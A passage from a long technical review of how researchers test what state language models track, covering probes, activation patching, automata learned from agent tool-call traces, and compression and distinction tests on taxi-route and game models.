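The old value was bound to survive in this sense because, in these models, later tokens cannot alter the activations at earlier positions. Whatever the model computed at "cheap" stays there. A model could still record at the decision point which value is current, as the automaton does, but the probes showed little sign of this. They picked the current value 51% to 59% of the time in dialogues constructed for the purpose, and 48% to 58% of the time in SGD.

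To test whether the models use the original words, Dokme and Heck blocked every later position from attending to them. The models then chose the correct value in 20% to 24% of cases, down from 47% to 61%. Blocking other words of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The probes for active slots gave almost the same readings as before, so blocking the words removed the value but not the information that the slot had one.

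In another experiment, they replaced the activations at the words that gave a value with activations from a conversation that had a different value there. The models wrote the other conversation's value 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 9% to 12% without the replacement.

They then tested whether an update reduces the influence of the old words. They wrote 214 pairs of conversations in which a user gives a value, later gives another, and finally either confirms or cancels the change. The two conversations in a pair differ only in that last message. Blocking the words for the original value lowered its log-probability, relative to the other value, by an average of 14.7 when the user had cancelled the change and 6.3 when the user had confirmed it. Some drop is expected either way, because the value appears only in the blocked words. The smaller drop after a confirmation shows that the models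 take the update into account, but the old words still affect the probabilities after it.

This influence rarely changes the final query in Qwen-7B or Llama-8B. In simulated bookings where the user had changed a value, Qwen wrote only the outdated value in 29 of 753 cases and Llama in 121 of 884. The outdated words caused some of these errors, since blocking them corrected 17 of Qwen's (59%) and 47 of Llama's (39%), while blocking unrelated or random words corrected 7% to 11%. When the query was already correct, blocking the outdated words made it wrong about 1% of the time or less, while blocking the current value's words made it wrong 90% of the time for Qwen and 84% for Llama.

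### Append, select, deploy

Dokme and Heck describe this behaviour as "append, select, deploy". The model appends new values without erasing the old ones, then has to select the value that applies and deploy it to the query. An automaton does all three steps in a single table lookup, so it cannot show which one went wrong in the model.

They used the distinction to sort the constraints that models left out of their queries. For each missing constraint, they checked whether the probe showed the slot as active and whether the model preferred the right value once given the slot's name. As a simple repair, they then added only the slot's name to the query and let the model continue. The table gives the results for Qwen-7B.

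| Apparent reason for the omission | Cases | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The slot does not look active | 230 | 48% |
| The slot looks active, but the model prefers a wrong value | 38 | 13% |
| The slot looks active and the model does not prefer a wrong value | 197 | 93% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55% |

The 93% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had already checked the model's preferred value with the slot's name in place. It still shows that many omissions do not come from lost information, since the model could produce the value once prompted to mention the slot.

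They also built a controller that corrects queries before they reach the database. It adds a slot if the probe gives that slot a probability above 0.7 and removes one if the probability is below 0.5, unless the user's words still support it. To find each slot's latest value in the user's messages, the controller uses fixed rules rather than the activations. On 1,000 simulated bookings for each of five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of successful bookings rose from 27.2% to 37.1%.

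Some of this improvement did not require reading the model's activations. Just removing invalid slots and values from the queries raised the share of correct queries to 44.5%. A small separate model that wrote out the full dialogue state led to as many successful bookings as the controller (37.2%), but fewer exactly correct queries (54.9%). Better queries also have a limited effect, since even nearly perfect ones gave a success rate of only 42.3%.

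In conversations written by people, 21% of the values never appeared in the user's messages, which caused a problem for the controller's rules. For example, a user might say "book it" to accept a restaurant the system suggested. An extracted automaton would have the same problem if its input abstraction read only the user's messages, because it would miss these values.

### Objects in boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied a simpler world with more frequent changes. A text says which objects are in each of seven boxes, then describes operations that add, remove or move objects. The model then has to complete a final phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". An automaton for one object needs eight states, one for each box and one for "nowhere". Together, one automaton per object would track the whole world.

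The researchers trained two sets of probes to read these states from CodeLlama-13B at the final word, "the". The first set predicted which of eight possible locations each object was in, and the second predicted only whether each object was in the box the question asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set's accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the second set's reached almost 0.9 (chance is 0.5).

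The second figure makes the probes look slightly better than they were, because most objects are not in the queried box. These probes found 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of the objects they reported were there. They still did far better than similar probes at the box numbers inside each operation, which found 29% of the objects, with only 13% of their reports correct. A box's contents were therefore much easier to decode after the box was queried.

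A model could also work through the operations in order, layer by layer, after reading the question. Earlier contents of the box should then be readable in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order and concluded that the model gathers the relevant facts from the text in parallel. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same patterns.

These results come from models that often got the task wrong, and a model that tracked the boxes more reliably might do it differently. CodeLlama handled empty boxes badly, and even with those excluded, it listed a box's contents correctly only 2% to 29% of the time, depending on the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B was correct 26% to 56% of the time in the format used for the probes, though with two worked examples in the prompt it reached 91% after one operation and 57% after seven.

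In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) reached a similar conclusion about four Gemma and Llama models, all of which could be tested on texts with a single swap. For example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, the text swaps their contents, and a question asks what is in Box R. An automaton would record "sock" for Box R as soon as it read the swap. Activation patching showed that the models instead stored the swap as information about the boxes. When asked the question, they used that information to redirect the search from Box R to Box S, and retrieved "sock" from where the text first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of heads.

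The structure of transformers favors looking up facts when a question arrives. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that a model that instead updated its state after every sentence would eventually run out of layers. Looking up the facts later avoids this, provided that the answer doesn't depend on a long chain of changes.

### The "remove" tag

Looking up a box's contents is harder after an object has been removed, because the text still contains the statement that the object was there. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles removal by marking the object's name with a "remove tag", which makes the model less likely to mention the object later.

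A probe could read the tag both at the object's name and at the box number in the sentence about the removal. To see which one mattered, the researchers erased the information the probe used. Erasing it at the object's name in the early layers made the model list the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The tag that the model uses therefore marks the object as removed but doesn't identify the box. This was enough for the original test, in which each object existed only once and operations removed it only from the box it was in.

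If the hat is in Box 3, an instruction to remove it from Box 0 should leave a correct automaton's state unchanged. A model that tags the hat itself would treat it as gone from every box. Tang and colleagues used this difference to predict three kinds of error and tested each on 300 texts. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
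| --- | --- | --- |
| The text removes an object from a box it is not in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 66% of CodeLlama's errors in the first situation and 73% in the second, using the best layer for each. It corrected only 24% when the object had come back, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this error, so it must use something more than a permanent tag to account for the order of operations.

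### Does a failed probe mean that there is no state?

A probe can miss information that is stored in a different form or place than the probe was designed to read. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B on short stories in which people walk between rooms, pick up objects and put them down. A linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence gave an object's correct location 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1% from the same activations, and 97.3% when it could use only the story so far.

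The decoder tracks where each person is and who holds each object, using each sentence's activations to decide what has changed. A fixed rule then places each held object with its holder and leaves every other object where it was. The decoder therefore carries the state from one sentence to the next. When Liu removed this ability from the part that tracks people, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 50.9%. The activations need only show what happened in the current sentence, and the running state may exist only in the decoder. In effect, Liu built a set of small probabilistic automata that take activations as input instead of words. Their success shows that Qwen represents the events reliably, but not that it stores the resulting state of the world.

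The models' own answers are stronger evidence against relying on the probes. Dokme and Heck tested the models on pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values but ended with different messages, so that a different value was current in each. They counted a pair only if the model gave the correct value in both dialogues. Qwen-7B succeeded on 3% of the pairs, Qwen-72B on 60% and Llama-70B on 72%. When the probe at the decision point was wrong, Qwen-72B, Llama-70B and Mistral-24B still gave the right value 76% to 82% of the time. The information must therefore have been somewhere in the models, or they computed it while writing the answer. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, but the researchers tried them only on four of the smaller models.

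Correct answers after many changes also don't show that a model keeps a state. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, told models about three people in a line who swap places up to ten times, then asked which side of one person another was standing on. GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 96% to 100% of the time after one or more swaps, without writing out its reasoning. Llama3-70B did little better than guessing from the second swap onwards. GPT-4o could have given its answers either by storing the order or by working it out when asked.

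Some transformers do build intermediate results. The models that Li and colleagues trained on rearrangements combined neighbouring steps in an associative scan. Tang and colleagues suggest that this was less necessary for their own models because the text named each object and specified which object each operation affected. What a model stores may therefore depend on how much of the answer it can copy from the text.

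### Using the automaton as a specification

An automaton can describe what a model should do even if the model stores nothing like the automaton's states. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* gives an example in which a user asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. An automaton for this game would track the range of numbers still possible, and there are 5,050 such ranges. After the first two answers, the range is 1 to 40, so the automaton would identify "higher" for 70 as an error, whether or not the model ever stored a number.

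As with the brackets, the correct automaton for the boxes would also have suggested the missing tests. If its symbols include the box number, its table has an entry for removing the hat from Box 0 while the hat is in Box 3, a case the original test never covered.

Extracting the model's actual behaviour would be harder. Llama-3.1-70B left out the object in 49% of the texts that removed it from the wrong box, so its answer depended on details such as the other objects in the text. An automaton for one object does not read those details, so it could at best record how often the model gave each answer.

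In the booking example, suppose the model searches for a cheap restaurant after the third turn. The automaton shows that the price range is wrong and should have changed to "moderate" in the third message. It cannot show whether the model failed to select "moderate" or selected it but failed to write it. But the researcher can use the automaton to choose which words to block in the next experiment. If blocking "cheap" in the first message corrects the query, the old value was interfering.

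## What do automata learned from the actions of language-model agents explain?

Before an automaton can follow a restaurant booking, a researcher has to turn free text into symbols such as "price = moderate". This step is much easier for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to search files, edit a file or run a program. Each call names its tool, and an agent usually has a few dozen tools at most, so an automaton can read an alphabet of tens of symbols instead of a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Hundreds of thousands of records of agents' actions, called traces, are also public.

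Agents are therefore the easiest case in which to extract automata from large models doing realistic work. However, the automaton describes the combined behavior of the model, the tools, the user and the harness, because a trace depends on all of them. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

### Building an automaton from traces

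L* needs a label for any string it proposes, but a researcher can't easily make an agent take an arbitrary series of actions. The alternative is to learn from traces of what agents did, which contain no examples of what they would not do. A machine that accepts every sequence and one that accepts only the recorded sequences both fit any set of traces, so the learner needs a rule for deciding which states to merge.

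Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a very simple rule. Their method has four steps.

1. Map each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit". For a tool call, this is usually the tool's name.
2. Build a prefix tree, a branching diagram with a separate node for each different beginning of a trace.
3. Merge all nodes that the same activity leads to.
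4. Drop any transition that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.

For example, the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute" has a prefix tree that is a chain of six nodes, including the start. The third step merges the two nodes that follow "search", which turns part of the chain into a loop and leaves five states.

| Current state | Possible next activities |
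| --- | --- |
| Start | User |
| User | Search |
| Search | Edit, execute |
| Edit | Search |
| Execute | None |

Every state accepts, so the machine rejects a sequence only when a transition is missing. It now also accepts sequences that were not in the data, such as "user, search, execute" or a run that alternates between searching and editing many times. The table shows the machine before the fourth step, which is meant for large sets of traces. If one run in a thousand went straight from "user" to "execute", this step would remove that transition. With only this one trace, it would remove at least one of the two transitions out of "search", because each occurs once.

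Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks. The automata had between 7 and 43 states and a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on held-out traces. Replay fitness is the average share of a trace's activities for which the automaton has a transition. The table compares four of the automata with those from two older algorithms, Alergia and RPNI. Alergia merges nodes of the prefix tree when similar activities follow them with similar frequency. RPNI is designed for data that include examples of strings to reject.

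| Dataset | States (fitness), Cho and colleagues | States (fitness), Alergia | States (fitness), RPNI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 (0.999) | 35 (0.999) | 59,510 (0.646) |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 (1.000) | 149 (1.000) | 382 (1.000) |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 43 (1.000) | 75 (0.999) | 63,897 (0.491) |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 7 (1.000) | 24 (0.999) | 21,255 (0.929) |

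RPNI had no negative examples and ran out of time on three of these four datasets, so its huge automata are weak evidence of how complex the behaviour is. The small automata in the first column don't show that the behaviour is simple either, because that method always produces one state per activity plus a start state. The telecom data, for example, has 42 activities and so gets 43 states.

High replay fitness is also easy to achieve. Another algorithm, EDSM, merged all states into one that accepts any sequence, and the resulting automaton had the maximum fitness of 1.000.

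Cho and colleagues checked whether their own automata were this permissive by testing them on random sequences and on real traces with the steps shuffled. The automata rejected all the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled traces. But an automaton rejects a trace if even one transition is missing, so long traces are easy to reject. SWE-agent traces have 87 steps on average. Even if each pair of neighbouring activities in a shuffled trace of that length had a 90% chance of being allowed, all 86 pairs would be allowed only about 0.01% of the time.

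Smaller changes are a harder test, but across seven datasets the automata rejected 77% to 100% of traces with one activity replaced and 61% to 98% of those with one activity deleted. They therefore capture some rules about order. In the airline customer-service data, for example, a tool call cannot directly follow a message to the customer, because the customer has to reply first.

### One step of memory

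Since the state is just the last activity, the automaton cannot show that an agent remembers anything earlier. Suppose agents always edited a file after their first search and ran a program after their second. The two searches would need separate states under the Myhill–Nerode definition, but the automaton would merge them and show only that either action can follow a search.

In the SWE-agent data, the automaton's state often doesn't record even the agent's last command. The computer's replies arrive as user messages, which make up half of all activities. When the agent chooses its next command, the automaton is therefore usually in the state "user message", which doesn't show whether the agent has just searched or edited.

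Cho and colleagues measured how much earlier activities help predict the next one. Without any context, the uncertainty about the next SWE-agent activity was 2.16 bits. Knowing the last activity reduced it to 1.06 bits, and knowing the last two reduced it to 0.80. Adding a third made almost no further difference. In a separate comparison, a predictor using the last seven activities needed 0.687 bits per activity, while the automaton needed 1.071. Adding the automaton's state to that predictor's input lowered its figure only to 0.686. On all twelve datasets, the automaton predicted the next activity almost exactly as well as a simple table of which activity follows which.

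A Markov chain fitted to traces can pass a reasonable test and still miss how a step depends on earlier ones. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) generated 15 sets of artificial traces in which each step depended on the previous two, then fitted chains with only one step of memory. A test of whether each chain predicted the right distribution of times to success rejected none of them. A direct comparison with two-step chains rejected all 15. Tran-Truong and Le have not yet run these tests on raw traces from real coding or customer-service agents.

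### Predicting failure

Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict which runs would fail. They gave a classifier statistics for each state, such as the number of visits, the length of messages and the rate of errors, along with measures of how unusual the transitions were. On nine datasets, its AUROC (the same measure as the AUC reported for LUNA) ranged from 0.70 for SWE-smith, a set of synthetic coding runs, to 0.94 for the telecom data. Whether the automaton could replay a trace predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

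Most of these statistics can be computed without an automaton because each state stands for one activity. For example, the number of visits to the "edit" state is the number of edits. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier using statistics for each state reached 0.813, and one using only the sequence of activities reached 0.793. The first also had information about message content, which could explain the small difference.

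A longer memory might not help here. When Cho and colleagues based their measures of unusual transitions on the last two activities, the average AUROC fell by 0.021.

They also tested a monitor that watches for repetition and flags SWE-agent runs that are likely to fail. On average, it flagged a run 32% of the way through. Its F1 was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have given, since 84% of the runs failed. A version with a stricter threshold raised no false alarms but caught only 11% of the failures.

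### The model and the harness

The customer-service traces in tau2-bench came from four older models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of the three types of service, one automaton built from all four models' traces replayed every model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern of behaviour is "shaped more by the deployment harness than by the LLM".

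The perfect score is expected, because the automaton was built from traces from every model. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and replay another's. In that test, average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models mostly used the same transitions. But they also had the same tools and the same rules about when the customer speaks. Showing that the harness matters more than the model would have required varying the harness too.

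Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, compared 80 models across 50 harnesses. They calculated 318 features of each trace, such as how often the model planned and how often one kind of action followed another, and subtracted the estimated effects of the task and the harness. Seventy-nine features were stable within each model and differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that most often stated what they would do next, while GPT-5.1 was among those that did so least often.

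A feature could qualify even if the model explained only 10% of the remaining variation, so these results do not show that the model matters more than the harness. They are also compatible with the results for the four models. Replay fitness depends on which transitions are possible, and the harness may largely determine that. Many of the features Zhao and colleagues measured concern how often something happens, which replay fitness ignores. For example, an agent that searches twice before editing and one that searches 20 times can have the same automaton.

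### ATLAS

A tool's name can be too coarse a symbol, because an agent may use one command-running tool for many purposes. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to choose the symbols. The model reads all the traces for a task, proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then labels every step of each trace with an action and a result. Alergia learns a Markov chain from the labelled traces.

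Alergia can keep two states with the same label separate if what follows them differs enough. The chain can therefore record more than the last step, unlike the automata of Cho and colleagues.

The case study used a security-testing agent that looked for weaknesses in 12 practice computers, with 20 runs on each. Analysts could see from the chains where the agent usually explored, where it looped and which discoveries led to success. On one computer, the agent had everything it needed after a particular discovery, but it finished the task immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. A certain early step also often led to a malformed command, which a developer could investigate. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 runs per computer.

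Some of the chains were too large to read easily. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They reduced another from 41 states to 7 by keeping the most likely transitions and merging states that formed loops, but the merging hid an important step in a group of exploratory ones.

DeepSeek V4 Flash both produced the traces and labelled them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no human check of the labels and have yet to test whether the chains help users. The model also received each whole trace at once, so it may have labelled a discovery useful partly because the run later succeeded. That would make the link between that discovery and success look stronger than it was.

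The chains do contain useful information about which actions work in the tasks. A small model given step-by-step suggestions from the chains succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without help. However, this result doesn't show how the original agent chose its actions.

### Policies with the whole state in the prompt

If the prompt contains everything the language model needs to know about the current situation, there is no hidden memory to find. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, relied on this to build exact automata for small games. They start with a complete model of the game, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action. They describe the first position in a prompt, ask the language model for an action, and add every position that could result to the automaton. They repeat this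 for each new position until no more appear.

The result is a Markov chain of everything that can happen when the language model plays. Model checking, a method for proving properties of such systems, then gives the exact probability of a bad outcome. In one game, the player crosses a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. Each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. For four of the five models, the probability of falling in was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a program trained on the game. The models had only a few billion parameters, so these figures are not evidence about current ones.

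The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero. Its chain had only four positions, and the rules of the game imply that these were the top row of the grid. The model must have answered "up" every time, so it slid along the edge and never reached a hole or the goal. The chain proves that the model never does anything else in this game, though a test run would also have shown this behaviour.

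The proof applies only to this exact prompt and to a model with fixed random seeds, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It also requires a game with few positions. One model had not finished a simplified stock-trading game after five hours. Most agents have their earlier actions and results in the prompt, so every different history would be a separate state, and the number of states would again become unmanageable.

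### Where runs fail and why

Automata learned from traces of an agent's actions can show where the agent gets stuck. Cho and colleagues found that failed SWE-agent runs contained an average of 55 loops, compared with 25 in successful runs. In WebArena, however, successful runs had more loops than failed ones (9.9 compared with 6.4), perhaps because the agents needed to explore.

Cho and colleagues sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into two groups. In the first, 44% of the failures, the runs were long and kept repeating the same steps, often while editing. The other 56% were much shorter, and nearly all ended with the agent submitting its work. The activities in these shorter runs look much like those in a successful run. The agents probably made the wrong edit, but the automaton records only that they edited.

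We can also find where a run went wrong by looking for a step it missed. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, merged the prefix trees of three successful runs of an agent that operated a code editor. They treated a step as essential if it was on every path to success. A new run passed if it contained all the essential steps in order. The method correctly separated 11 successful runs from 14 failed ones, though the test was small and artificial. With only three examples, the method could also mistake a common step for a necessary one.

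Explaining the failures was harder. The software under test was faulty in 11 of the 14 failed runs, and the method correctly identified the cause in eight of those. In the other three, the agent had made a mistake, and the method correctly identified the cause in one.

ATLAS left a similar question open. In one run, the security-testing agent ran an extra check although it already had the information it needed. The chain shows that such inefficient choices were common, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they do not know exactly why the agent made this one. It might have overlooked the earlier result or followed a habit from training.

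To distinguish such explanations, a researcher has to change what the model reads or computes. In the five-state example, the automaton shows that the agent may edit a file or run a program after a search. The researcher could restart the agent from that point with different search results and see whether it still edits the file.

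## Which method best establishes what state a model tracks: extraction, probing or circuit analysis?

To explain why an agent edited a file or a model left out a bracket, we usually need to know what the model was tracking. Extraction, probing and circuit analysis provide different evidence about this. We can compare them by using each to test the claim that a model tracks whether it is inside a quoted string.

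The claim that a model tracks whether a string is open could mean that its predictions depend on whether the string is open, that its activations contain this information, that it uses the information, or that it carries a running state forward and updates it at each quotation mark. The sparse model that closes strings, for instance, gives the right answers by looking up the opening mark, without carrying a state forward.

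### Extraction

To use extraction, the researcher chooses an input abstraction and a rule for turning the model's probabilities into labels, but doesn't have to specify which states to look for. The researcher then measures how closely the extracted table matches the model's behavior on new text. The claim that the model tracks which kind of quote opened a string would fail if the table had a single state for both single-quoted and double-quoted strings, or if it let a single quote close a double-quoted string. In either case, the researcher could find a short text on which the model goes wrong and check it by hand.

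Extraction can also find states that nobody thought to look for. If the input abstraction includes `#` and the line break, the table might have a fourth state for comments, where the apostrophe in `# don't` doesn't open a string. A researcher who trained a probe only for "inside a string" could miss this state, but extraction would miss it too without these symbols in the input abstraction.

Adriaensen and Maene's extractions for parity showed that the table is also only as reliable as the search for counterexamples. The table also doesn't show where in the model the state is represented.

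### Probing, control tasks and removal tests

To train a probe, the researcher has to specify the variable in advance and label every position in the training text as inside or outside a string. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new text at each layer and position. This accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because if 80% of the tokens are outside strings, a probe that always predicts "outside" is right 80% of the time.

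A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the researcher gives each token in the vocabulary a random label, such as "heads" or "tails", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. If it scores 95% on quoted strings but 60% on the random labels, memorisation probably doesn't explain the first result. A score of 93% on the random labels would make the 95% weak evidence.

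Another useful control is to probe an untrained copy of the model, which shows how much a probe can read from the tokens before the model has learned anything. In some of Abdullah X's experiments, that was nearly everything.

The researcher should also test the probe on new kinds of text. In their subject–verb experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained one probe to read whether the subject was singular or plural and another to count the distracting phrases between subject and verb. On sentences unlike the training data, the first probe was still at least 99% accurate, but the second had an R² of −12.3, far worse than always guessing the average.

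A failed probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't track the state, and a successful one doesn't show that the model uses the information. Removal tests check whether the model uses it by deleting the directions the probe relies on and seeing whether the model still closes strings correctly. A fair test also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison, because deleting almost any direction can hurt performance somewhat.

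Removal tests can give both false negatives and false positives. Deleting the quotation state just before the output might have no effect because the model has already used it, as probably happened with bracket depth. If the deleted directions also carry other information, such as whether a comma is likely, the model might fail for an unrelated reason.

### Circuit analysis

In circuit analysis, the researcher measures how interventions, such as activation patching between `x = 'ab` and `x = "ab`, affect the closing mark. Li and colleagues express the effect of a patch as a share of the original difference between the two prompts. Let D be the log-probability of `"` minus that of `'`. Suppose that D is 4 for the double-quoted prompt and −4 for the single-quoted one, and that copying one activation from the first run into the second raises D from −4 to 2. The patch has then restored

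(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

of the difference. A result near 1 means that the activation carries nearly all the information that separates the two prompts.

The results are easier to interpret if the researcher writes down in advance what results each possible mechanism would produce. Li and colleagues did this for their rearrangement task. A probe at layer 4 should find the correct order for roughly the first four positions if the model works step by step, but for roughly the first 16 if it uses an associative scan.

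Suppose the researcher prevents tokens from the middle of the string onwards from attending to the opening quotation mark. If the model looks up the mark, its accuracy should fall to chance, but if it carries the state forward, its accuracy should not change. If neither prediction holds, both hypotheses need revising.

The main weakness of circuit analysis is that its results depend on the choice of prompts. A circuit that closes the string in `x = "ab` might fail on `x = "it's`, and the model might use other components for triple-quoted strings. Blocking one component may also have no effect because another performs the same function, so a failed intervention is stronger evidence against the proposed circuit than against the claim that the model tracks the state.

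### Comparing pairs of texts

A researcher can also use pairs of texts to test a model against the Myhill–Nerode definition without extracting an automaton. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two such tests. In the compression test, both texts lead to the same state of the correct automaton, so the model should allow the same continuations after each. In the distinction test, they lead to different states, so the model should allow some continuations after only one of them. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, such as 0.01.

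Suppose the symbols are `'`, `"`, a letter `a` and an end marker, which is valid only outside a string. The texts `x = 'ab` and `x = "ab` lead to different states. With at most two characters before the end marker, exactly four continuations are valid after the first text but not the second: `'`, `'a`, `a'` and `"'`, each followed by the end marker. Distinction recall is the share of these four that the model allows after the first text and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of all continuations the model treats this way that are in fact valid only after the first text.

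A model that lets either quotation mark close any string allows the same continuations after both texts, so its recall is zero. It still passes the compression test on `x = 'ab` and `y = "n" + 'c`, which should share a state. A model whose predictions are wrongly affected by an earlier, finished string might distinguish the first two texts but fail this compression test.

Checking only the next symbol would miss the first model's error, because the model correctly allows any character and forbids the end marker after both `x = 'ab` and `x = "ab`. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example based on Connect-4. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, but its distinction recall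 is zero.

### Taxi routes and games

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The correct automaton has a state for each combination of current intersection and destination. The map has 4,580 intersections, so there are about 21 million states, but the tests need only a sample of them. Each compression test used a pair of texts that lead to the same state. The researchers generated 30 continuations from one text, and the pair failed if the model disallowed any of them after the other.

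| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

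All the trained models did very well on the older tests in the first two columns of results, but two did badly on the new ones. Low scores on the new tests went along with fragile behaviour. Replacing 1% of the turns made by the model trained on shortest paths with random legal turns left only 69% of its routes valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

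The tests also distinguished between two Othello-playing transformers that had both done well on the older tests. The one trained on artificial games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle with three people but scored 0.21 for compression on these puzzles. These models are old, so the results are now useful mainly for showing how the tests work.

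A low compression score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is failing to track the state, because a pair fails if any one of its 30 continuations fails. If each continuation failed independently 2.3% of the time, only about half the pairs would pass, since 0.977^30 is about 0.5.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of Manhattan in the random-walk model's activations. In one experiment, they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections for the edit.

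They also tested the transitions between states by adding the direction that represents an intersection to the activations, giving the model a turn to make, and recording which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of the streets tested, which comes close to reading an automaton's transition table from inside a transformer. The model also carried its position forward, unlike the transformers that looked up brackets. Erasing the activations that encoded recent positions damaged its estimate of its current position, but erasing the earlier moves did not.

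Beckmann and colleagues then inspected 146 pairs of texts from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both texts. The errors came later, during long continuations unlike the training routes. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the turns in both texts the same, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout the route raised the original score from 0.524 to 0.691.

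A failed compression test therefore shows that the model doesn't reliably behave like the automaton over the continuations tested, but the model may still represent the state. The original conclusion is better supported for the other two models, where Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model.

Changing the training objective can bring a transformer closer to an automaton. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to predict the next token and also to predict their next hidden vector from the current vector and that token. The second objective rewards the model for having a state with a fixed update rule, like a DFA's. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small taxi models, it raised the compression score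 only from 0.523 to 0.556, but a probe for the transitions between intersections improved from 82% to 95%.

Better compression can also make distinction worse. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a training objective that brought texts with the same future closer together slightly reduced distinction precision on the taxi routes. A model that treated all texts as leading to the same state would pass every compression test, so researchers need to report both compression and distinction scores.

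### Teaching the model a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different test, the inductive bias probe, which unlike an ordinary probe examines the model's answers rather than its activations. The researcher gives each state of the correct automaton a random label, 0 or 1, trains the model on a small set of labelled texts, and records its answers on new ones. After many rounds with different labels, the researcher calculates two scores. The first measures whether the model respects state, meaning that it gives the same answer to texts that share a state. The second measures whether it distinguishes state, meaning that it often gives different answers to texts that do not.

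For quotation marks, one round might use the label 1 for "inside double quotes" and 0 for the other two states. A model that already tracks the three states should learn this rule from a few examples, while one that doesn't might learn another rule that happens to fit them, such as giving a 1 to texts with capital letters.

Transformers did poorly in tests by Vafa and colleagues. In one test, each symbol moved an agent left or right along a line of five positions or left it in place. A transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than one without that training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. The models tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same legal moves.

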